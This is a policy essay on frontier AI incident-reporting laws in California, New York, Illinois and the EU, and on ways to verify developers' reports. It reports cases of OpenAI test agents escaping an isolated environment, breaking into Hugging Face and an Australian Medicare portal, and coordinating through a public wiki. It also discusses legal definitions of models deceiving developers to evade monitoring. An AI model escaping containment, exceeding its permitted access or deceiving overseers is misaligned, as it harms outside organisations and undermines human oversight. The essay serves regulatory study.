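Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
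2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to produce it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control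 of its developer or user.

These definitions set a very high threshold for reporting. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the country's most capable model, the developer would probably not have to report the theft unless somebody got hurt. It is also unclear whether harm from a catastrophic risk has to reach 50 casualties or $1 billion to count. The more natural reading is that it does, but a cyberattack that does $10 million of damage might also count as a small instance of a risk that could have done far more.

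### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its rules on reporting incidents are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

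Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, whose duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The recipients and secrecy rules in the table come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed text of the bill, which predates the enacted version.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The exact deadlines are in a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the code.

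| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, any appropriate authority | Exempt from public records requests |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | The new office in the Department of Financial Services; in 24-hour cases, any appropriate authority | Exempt from public records requests, even after the office shares the report with other agencies |
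| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer has good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General; in 24-hour cases, any appropriate authority | Exempt from public records requests |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | The developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model led to a serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

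According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul wanted New York to adopt California's 15-day deadline and require reports only of incidents that had definitely taken place, but legislators got both changed. The second change may matter more. If a company has good reason to suspect an incident on 1 March but does not confirm it until 20 March, New York would require the report by 4 March and California by 4 April.

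The EU also asks for much more information than California does. California requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. The company may send more later but doesn't have to. Under the European code, the first report also describes the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the root cause and mention any pattern of near misses that seems connected.

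A regulator could use the European reports to work out why incidents happen, but could use the Californian form for little more than counting them.

The European list is also broader, and expressly includes the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt. The three state laws use almost the same four categories of incident as each other, so a company with nothing to report in California will usually have nothing to report in New York or Illinois.

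### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing dangerous things, and it believed that the test environment was well isolated. But the models escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data.

Hugging Face's investigators traced about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The investigators think the agents were looking for material that would help them with the test. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to such tests.

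Hugging Face told the public about the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, says that the company found on 20 July, four days after this disclosure, that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had informed the European Commission by 23 July.

That order of events is a problem for any duty to report incidents, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since alleged that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping before the attack. If that is true, OpenAI could have obeyed a strict reporting duty and still told the government too late to prevent the breach.

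### Why California did not require a report

California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The four categories largely explain why. OpenAI had certainly lost control of its models, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was killed or hurt. The harm was also far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

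Only the deception category arguably covers the incident. A model that breaks out of a test environment gets around its developer's controls, but it can do that without deceiving anyone. Officials would also have had to conclude that the breach showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exception for evaluations would probably not have protected OpenAI, because the company designed the test to measure hacking, not whether the models would deceive OpenAI. A bolder official might have demanded a report, but California's decision not to is understandable.

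The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would have made no difference, because the same categories would have applied and a 72-hour deadline helps only with events that the law covers.

California found out more by using its investigative powers. Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the beginning of October (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026).

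According to the complaint, OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators there had been more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and objects that the suit appears to single it out over something every major AI lab has found, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports.

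If the complaint is right, investigators learned about more than 50 incidents that were unknown to the public and that SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report. This would show that audit access can uncover incidents without a reporting duty. But Bonta knew whom to investigate because Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and OpenAI had admitted responsibility. Nobody would have sent a subpoena if the intrusion had gone unnoticed, as it might have at a smaller company.

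### What OpenAI told the European Union

On 23 July, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission of the breach, and praised the "good collaboration", according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. He would not say what OpenAI had reported. If OpenAI learned of its models' role on 20 July, it notified the Commission within the code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

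The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August. By 1 September it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. It then sent requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The office had learned what happened from the reports, and it used its power to demand information to request the remaining details.

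Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act reaches. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that similar incidents in future may not be reportable. One difficulty is that the Act excludes models still in research and development. OpenAI had already released one of the models in the Hugging Face test. A company testing only unreleased models would have a better argument that the Act did not apply, although the code calls for signatories to report serious incidents throughout a model's life.

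OpenAI's other incidents show how uncertain the EU reporting duty is in practice. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers to leave results and hints for each other. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report but would not say when, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI reported the incident before or after the researchers exposed it.

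OpenAI did not formally report another incident, which involved the code repository RubyGems. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article notes that the Act does not make entirely clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI may have thought this one was too minor. A regulator that wants consistent reports should publish examples of reportable incidents, or each company will choose the threshold that suits it.

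### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later.

That would have been too slow under the European code if the access counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, and under New York's 72-hour limit if it counted as a critical safety incident. Even perfect compliance with either law might not have helped Australia, because reports under the RAISE Act go to an office in New York and reports under the AI Act go to officials in Europe. California and New York let those officials share reports with other parts of government, but they don't require the developer to warn the victim. The 24-hour rule comes closest, but it applies only if someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger.

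A law could easily fix this by requiring the developer to notify the owner of any outside system its model has entered. The owner needs the information more urgently than the regulator does, because the owner may have to fix the vulnerability or check whether anyone's medical records have leaked.

### Proposals to widen the duty

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published a brief on these gaps in September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, points out that the public had heard about the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies themselves and companies that their agents had attacked. It makes seven recommendations:

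1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of serious enough incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell which developer's agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers have to preserve.
6. Try out "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly.
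7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

Reporting near misses and covering incidents before release seem the most important recommendations, because most of the others help only after the authority has heard about an incident. Together they would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach even in California, since models that can escape a test and break into another company could plausibly have done catastrophic damage. They would also cover an incident on 20 September, when an agent allegedly escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. A regulator would want to know about that delay even if the damage was trivial.

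The success of an investigation could depend on whether the company preserved its data. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, the European Commission worries that evidence of what led to an incident is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a company notices. The European code requires companies to keep their records of an incident for at least five years. It would also be sensible to require them to keep ordinary logs of what their agents do for some months, because nobody knows in advance which logs will matter.

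Telling agents apart matters most to victims. The agents on the German wiki identified themselves as OpenAI systems, but others might not. If an agent's activity carried a reliable label, a company like Hugging Face could call the right developer on the first day.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California for a narrower change, an amendment to SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). It wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger security throughout a model's development (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

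This would cover the Hugging Face breach, but it could miss agents writing notes to each other on a public wiki or a model deceiving its own developer, since these may not compromise anyone's confidential information. Requiring companies to monitor their models is a good idea because they can't report what they don't notice. OpenAI's statement also asks for monitoring, so legislators would still need to require developers to send the state what they find.

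### Too many reports

The most obvious objection to GovAI's first recommendation is that near misses are common and hard to define. Wei and Heim note that in July 2025 there was no agreed definition even of an AI incident. Almost any mistake by a capable model could have caused harm in some circumstances, so a company worried about a fine might report every mistake, as banks do with suspicious transactions.

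Two officials could handle 400 incident reports a year, even if each report took a full day to read. Five developers would file that many if each had 80 incidents a year, about as many as OpenAI has reportedly admitted to in total. The workload would become a problem if developers had to count each agent as a separate incident, since the German wiki case alone involved 3,103 agents. The European code sensibly lets a company put several similar incidents in one report if they happen within the same reporting period.

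The law could also treat near misses differently according to how serious they were. A company should report quickly whenever a model enters someone else's system without permission or escapes an environment meant to contain it. It could list the rest in its quarterly summary, with a count for each type and a sentence or two about the worst. The authority could use a sudden rise in a count to decide where to look, without anyone having to read thousands of reports about agents that tried to access something, were blocked, and stopped.

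### Fear of lawsuits

Companies may have a stronger objection, which is that their reports could be used against them in court. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents, and the Attorney General put the figure in a lawsuit. Other developers will have noticed, and a cautious lawyer will want to edit an engineer's frank report about a near miss before the company submits it.

The European Commission's template for incident reports states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This offers some reassurance, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in the report. Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours that would protect developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, and GovAI wants to pilot something similar.

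A narrow safe harbour for incident reports seems much better than a broad one. Suppose a developer reports that its agents damaged a hospital's computers. A narrow safe harbour would stop the state from using the report to punish the developer, but the hospital could still sue with evidence from its own records. A broad one would protect the developer from any claim about the incident, so a company could avoid paying for careless testing by reporting the incident on time. The narrow version would give companies a reason to report near misses, which leave few victims to sue, without excusing them for serious harm.

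The civil penalty in this lawsuit is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and there are two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. An injunction that changed how OpenAI tests models could cost it far more.

### Trade secrets

A short statement that a model got out of a test environment reveals little to a competitor. The European root-cause analysis is more sensitive because it covers what the model produced, the inputs involved and how the safeguards failed, which could also help an attacker. All three state laws keep incident reports out of public records, and New York's exemption still applies after the office passes a report to another part of government.

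This protects companies fairly well, but it also means a rival with the same weakness may never learn of it. GovAI wants regulators to share the lessons across the industry, much as NASA shares pilots' reports with the names removed. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which represents frontier developers, accepts part of this. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for warnings to reach the right people in time.

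The authority could warn other developers about the weakness and explain how to check for it, without naming the company or revealing anything about how its model works. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, it might have been enough to tell developers that a test environment had a way out even though its owner believed it was isolated, so that they could check their own environments the same day.

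### The same breach under federal proposals

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour, according to a CNA explainer from September 2026. Some other laws might apply to an incident, but they fit the Hugging Face breach poorly. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but OpenAI was not listed. Every state requires notice of some leaks of personal data, but Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached only a few datasets about hacking tests.

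The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill takes the core of the June draft of the Great American AI Act and combines transparency requirements, independent audits, incident reports and emergency powers. It would also override state laws on three functions.

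Whether the bill would have made OpenAI report the breach depends on how the bill defines an incident. If Congress copied California's four categories, OpenAI probably would not have had to report it. If the federal law also overrode state rules on incidents, it could make things worse, because states could no longer widen their own definitions. California's and New York's laws already have a less drastic way to avoid duplicate reports. Each lets its state office accept a report made under a federal rule that is at least as strict, and New York also requires the developer to send the state a copy.

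CNA describes another bill that would make companies report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". The bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach regardless of how much harm it did, because the agents left an environment that OpenAI had built to contain them. It might also have covered some of OpenAI's earlier incidents, and reports of those could have given officials a reason to ask about its test environments before July.

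The AI Kill Switch Act, another federal proposal, excludes structured testing. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers the breach, because its agents were taking a test when they got out of the test environment. A prosecutor would reply that Hugging Face was not part of the test and had not agreed to be. Legislators could settle this by exempting only what a model does inside the test environment. Researchers could then try to provoke dangerous behaviour without reporting every success, but they would have to report any model that got out.

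A separate Senate proposal would let the Commerce Secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions to prevent harm. This audit access could be very useful after an incident, but someone would still have to tell the Secretary that the incident had happened.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse with other unfinished bills on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In the meantime, a developer whose model escapes without injuring anyone will often have no duty to report the escape to any American authority.

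### Reporting how AI helps to build AI

Incident reports also miss important changes that go smoothly. A proposal from October 2026 would have companies report how they use AI to build AI. SB 53's quarterly summaries are currently the closest equivalent, but they cover only assessments of catastrophic risk. A company could hand most of its research over to its models within a year without having to report it, as long as it judged the risk acceptable.

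Governments have good reasons to want to know how companies use models in their own research. If models do more of that research, the next model may arrive sooner than officials expect, and fewer people will understand how it works. A mistake could also spread from one model to its successor. California's complaint against OpenAI cites an alleged incident involving the company's own research infrastructure, which suggests that models may also endanger the systems used to build them.

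Officials would learn more from the trend than from any single figure. Suppose a company reports that its models completed 10% of research tasks without human correction in one quarter, 20% in the next and 40% in the one after. Even though nothing has gone wrong, a legislature that needs a year to pass a law should probably start now, because if the share doubles again, only a fifth of the tasks will still need people three months later.

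These figures would mean little unless companies counted the same thing. One might count every line of code that a model suggests, while another counts only experiments that a model designs and runs by itself. It may be better to ask for concrete facts, such as which company systems a model can change without approval, how long models work before a person checks on them, and what share of the company's research computing goes to experiments that models have started.

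The trade secrets objection is more serious here than it is for incidents, because a company's rivals would like to know how much its models speed up its research. That is a reason to ask few questions and keep the answers confidential. California could add these questions to the confidential summary that its large developers already send every three months to an office that has to restrict who reads it.

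## Checking whether reports are true and complete

A company can break a reporting duty by sending a false report or by sending none. A false report gives an auditor a company to visit and a figure to check. If the company sends no report, the auditor has neither, and the authority usually has to learn from someone else that there was something to report.

### Factories that did not report

In 1986, two years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed and injured thousands of people, the US Congress required manufacturers to tell the EPA every year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. The EPA publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory.

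More than 19,000 facilities reported their releases for 1988. In *EPA's Toxic Release Inventory Program*, General Accounting Office testimony to the Senate, Peach (1991) said that at least 10,000 others should have reported but did not. By March 1990 the EPA had identified 403 of them, or about 4%. It had issued complaints against 209 and resolved 68.

Most of these facilities were probably not hiding anything. Brehm and Hamilton (1996) studied Minnesota facilities and found that ignorance of the rules explained missing reports better than deliberate evasion did. The offenders tended to be small and to release small amounts. The largest AI developers have lawyers who follow AI laws closely, but a smaller company that fine-tunes someone else's model might not know it has crossed a threshold. A letter explaining the rules may get such a company to report sooner than a fine would.

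Evans, Gilpatric and colleagues (2006) suggest in *Managerial incentives for compliance with environmental information disclosure programs* that false reports are harder to detect than missing ones. That may well be true of factories, because an official can find missing reports by comparing a business directory with the list of reports, while checking a factory's figures means measuring what it releases. An unreported training run is harder to find than an unreported factory, because there is no directory of training runs and, from outside a data centre, a run looks much like any other heavy use of the chips.

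### False reports that nobody intended

The EPA lets companies estimate their emissions, often by methods that the agency considers unreliable. In 2023 it received results from 20 facilities that it had required to install air monitors around their perimeters. Actual emissions were higher than the estimates in nearly every case, and often much higher, according to a ProPublica analysis in Planet Detroit (2025). ProPublica also found that a Fortune 500 company had submitted incorrect figures that made its own plant appear to have poisoned the air of suburban Portland.

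A company's own managers may also mislead it. Evans and colleagues model managers who compete for a bonus or promotion and can improve their results by releasing more pollution than they admit to head office. Suppose there are three managers, and cheating raises a manager's chance of winning the bonus from one-third to one-half. If the only punishment for being caught is losing the bonus, head office has to audit at least a third of the time to deter cheating. If the manager also pays a penalty as large as the bonus, auditing a ninth of the time is enough.

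An AI developer could have the same problem if it rewards teams for releasing models quickly. The executive who signs the report might sincerely believe a summary that leaves out a failed safety test. An auditor should therefore speak to the people who ran the tests as well as the people who wrote the report.

### Comparing reports with the air

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory with the chemical concentrations that EPA monitors measured. Plants reported large falls in emissions, but measured concentrations did not always fall by similar amounts.

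This doesn't prove that any particular plant lied, because a monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and from businesses too small to report. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore also checked the reported numbers themselves for signs of inaccuracy.

In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. This pattern is known as Benford's law, and the expected share for a first digit d is

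log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

Steady growth shows why low first digits are more common. If a plant's emissions grow by 10% a year, they take more than seven years to rise from 100 to 200 pounds but only about one year to rise from 900 to 1,000. The figure therefore begins with a 1 for much longer than it begins with a 9. People who guess or invent numbers often fail to reproduce this pattern.

If the monitors' readings for a chemical followed a similar pattern, with each higher first digit less common than the one before, De Marchi and Hamilton expected the plants' reports to follow it too. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not follow it. Both chemicals are heavily regulated, and De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were probably not reporting them accurately.

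*Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014) used Benford's law to study lead reports from before and after the EPA introduced a major lead rule in 2001. It found that the reports became significantly more accurate, so closer oversight seems to have helped.

Passing a Benford's law test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) found that total releases from 7,684 facilities fitted the law, and took this as a sign that errors and manipulation were not widespread. But if every facility reported half of what it released, the first digits would fit just as well. Adding all the chemicals together could also hide a problem in the reports for one of them.

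A test of first digits would not help much with AI, because there are too few reports. If 15 developers each reported one figure a quarter, the authority would expect fewer than three of the year's 60 figures to begin with a 9. The comparison with air monitors is a more useful precedent, because the companies did not supply the monitors' readings.

### Checking a declared amount of compute

The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model's training compute, training time and energy use, even if the model falls below the systemic-risk threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest using this information to estimate the compute in several ways and see whether the estimates agree.

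Suppose a developer declares a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25, on 10,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run should take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. If each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, the run should use about 7.8 million kilowatt-hours. But the developer's records show 34 million kilowatt-hours, enough for about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

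According to Erben and colleagues, estimates based on hardware and on the model's size can differ by a factor of two. They would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence that the developer had broken the rules. The more than fourfold gap in the example is suspicious but not conclusive, since the developer may have used the same chips for abandoned experiments. An official should ask for records of how the chips were used.

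Erben and colleagues think this method is highly feasible, because the Commission can already demand the figures. The method is too imprecise to settle cases close to the threshold. It also relies on the developer's own records, so it will catch careless reports more reliably than fraudulent ones.

A cloud company that rents chips to the developer can provide independent figures. It already records how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how they are connected, because it needs this information for billing and to run the service. Tens of thousands of closely connected chips working for weeks are good evidence of a large training run. The records give an upper limit on the size of the run, since the customer may have used some of the chips for other work.

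This works less well if the developer owns the cloud company or the data centre is in another country. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer could voluntarily ask its cloud company for the records and submit them as proof. A regulator should welcome this, but the developers most willing to do so will probably be those with nothing to hide.

### Finding runs that nobody declared

An authority looking for an undeclared run can start with the few companies that have enough chips to carry one out. Some of them announce their purchases. Meta, for example, said it was acquiring 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about eight days at 40% of their top speed.

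For companies that announce nothing, Erben and colleagues suggest that governments require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks must identify theirs to prevent money laundering. Biden's revoked order partly did this by telling American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who were training highly capable models. Governments could also require chip sellers to disclose large sales.

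Satellite images and electricity use can reveal clusters that nobody has reported. Erben and colleagues think such monitoring may be best kept as a last resort for companies under suspicion, because it is intrusive.

An official can also estimate a model's training compute from its scores on standard tests, because models trained with more compute generally perform better. If a company reports using 10^24 FLOP but its model performs like others that needed 5 × 10^25, the official has a reason to ask how, though the company may have found a more efficient way to train. Officials can afford to run this check on many models at once, but it can't find a model that the company keeps to itself.

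| Who could report | What they know | What they usually can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Who rents large numbers of chips, and for how long | What customers do with chips they own |
| Chip seller | Who bought the chips | Whether the buyer is training a model |
| Data centre or electricity supplier | Where the power goes, and how much | Whether the computers are training a model or, say, forecasting the climate |
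| Employee | What the company is training, and possibly whether it has reported it | What other teams are doing |
| Business that builds on the model | How the released model behaves | What happens inside the developer |

Each of these sources is much more useful when combined with the developer's own reports. Suppose a company has a cluster that performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10^26 over 90 days. The company declares a training run of 1.5 × 10^26, and its records show that serving customers and running small experiments took another 10^26. That leaves about 6 × 10^25 unexplained. The chips may have been idle, but this is enough for a run six times the EU's threshold, so an auditor checking the declared run should also ask whether there was an undeclared one.

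### Whistleblowers

Of the sources in the table, only an employee is likely to know both that a run took place and that the company did not report it. A large training run involves many people. If 100 employees know about an undeclared run, and each independently has a 1% chance of telling the authorities, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will.

Real employees do not decide independently whether to speak up, since a company that frightens one of them probably frightens the rest. They also need to know that the law required the company to report the run. EU law already protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues say the authorities could consider whether AI workers need more protection. A sensible rule would require a company to tell the staff working on a run whether it has reported the run.

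The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on others' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These businesses can formally complain that a developer has broken the Act, and a well-supported complaint can lead to an inquiry.

### What hardware can measure

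Checking reports would be simpler if chips kept a trustworthy count of their own operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of using hardware to oversee AI by how close each is to working.

Cloud companies' billing records are ready to use now. Electricity meters are too, at least for finding places that use a lot of power, though Ansari found no published figures on how often this method wrongly flags other computing as AI training. Customer identity checks need some engineering and coordination but no new science.

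Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. In one set of tests it was 95% accurate when customers cooperated. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs it flags could be false alarms if training runs are rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs a year, of which 100 are training runs, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will find 95 of the training runs, but it will also flag 495 other jobs. Its results would therefore help in deciding whom to question but would be a poor basis for fines.

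Counting operations securely on the chip itself needs more research. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they are meant for finding faults, not for convincing a regulator. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop a full system, and another four years to get it into enough chips. Even if they started at once, this would take five and a half to eight years, so any law passed now has to rely mainly on records and people.

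### The EU's power to ask questions and test models

Records are useful to a regulator only if it can get them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A spokesman said in September that the Commission can also recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

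Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked these developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release.

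Requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered the Commission's informal questions. In these cases a missing report did lead officials to the company, because the Commission already knew the company had a model and owed a summary.

The European Commission titled each of its first requests "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes requests to model developers as legally binding. According to Euractiv, however, a company risks a fine for not answering only after the Commission has sent a second request. This gives an honest company a chance to correct an oversight, but it also lets a slow company take longer to answer.

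If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can test the model itself. Testing is a strong check on a developer's claims about its model's abilities, but a weaker one on training compute, which officials can only estimate from the model's performance. They also can't test a model until they know it exists. Mondaq mentions powers to inspect premises and interview staff only for certain AI systems, such as those that a developer builds on its own model. To check claims about a training run, officials may therefore have to rely on documents more than they would like.

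The EPA had a similar problem with its inventory of toxic releases. The law that created the inventory gave the agency no explicit power to inspect the facilities that had to report, so the agency used inspection powers from other environmental laws. Peach asked Congress to give the agency explicit power to inspect these facilities.

### Outside auditors

Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. An auditor can spend weeks inside a company, with access that its managers might hesitate to give a government office. The state also doesn't have to hire the experts itself.

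To check whether a report is true, an auditor should start with the report and look for the records behind it. To check whether it is complete, the auditor should start with the records, such as a log of the company's largest computing jobs, and confirm that every job the law covers appears in a report. An auditor who does only the first check could approve every figure in a report and miss a training run that the report omits.

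Auditors also need to be independent of developers. If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who finds too many problems may lose a client. European banks pay their accountants too, but some countries require the accountants to report directly to the banking supervisor. AI laws could require auditors to report directly to the authority, so that developers could not withhold unfavorable findings.

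### Using reports to choose audits

An authority that can't audit everyone every year can use the reports to decide whom to audit first. The EPA contacts facilities that report the largest releases or the largest changes from the year before. It has also looked for facilities that reported identical quantities for more than two years, or gave significantly different figures to other EPA programmes, according to the EPA's *TRI Data Quality*.

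An AI authority could use much the same list. It might audit a developer whose declared compute falls sharply while its electricity use rises, or one that submits the same risk summary every quarter. It should also visit a company that runs thousands of AI agents but never reports a near miss.

Some audits should be random, because companies may learn what prompts an audit. Suppose an authority oversees 20 developers and can carry out six audits a year. It audits the four with the most suspicious reports and picks two of the other 16 at random. Each of those 16 has a one in eight chance of an audit that year, and about an even chance over five years. If the random audits keep finding errors in reports that looked fine, the authority needs a better way of choosing the other four.

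Reports are much easier to check when there are so few frontier developers. When Peach testified, the EPA had reviewed the data of only 27 of its 19,000 reporting facilities. An AI authority that did six audits a year could cover all 20 developers within four years. It would still need cloud companies and whistleblowers to tell it about any developer it didn't know of.

### Fines and the chance of being caught

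California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum equals about ten minutes of revenue, while the EU's is $1.5 billion.

Suppose both governments required notice of training runs and always imposed the maximum fine on a company they caught failing to report one. A company that cares only about money will report if reporting costs no more than the expected fine. Reporting might cost $50,000 if it means only paperwork, $1 million if the company also has to prepare a detailed technical file, or $30 million if it leads to a delay.

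| Cost of reporting | Chance of being caught needed with a $1 million fine | Chance needed with a $1.5 billion fine |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 5% | 0.003% |
| $1 million | 100% | 0.07% |
| $30 million | No chance is high enough | 2% |

The EPA had identified about 4% of the facilities that failed to report. If an AI authority identified the same share, failing to report would cost a company an average of $40,000 under California's maximum penalty, slightly less than the cost of the paperwork. Under the EU's maximum, it would cost $60 million, so even a company that expected reporting to cause a $30 million delay would lose less by reporting.

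Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, however. If the Commission fined the company a tenth as much, the chance of detection needed in the last row would rise from 2% to 20%. The EU's fine also deters small companies much less. A company with $100 million in revenue would face a maximum of about $15 million, which is not enough to make it accept a $30 million delay even if the Commission were certain to catch it.

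California's maximum fine seems far too low for any report that could lead to serious costs. It may work for short, routine reports from well-known companies. But a legislature that wants early warning of dangerous activities should tie the maximum to revenue, as the EU does.

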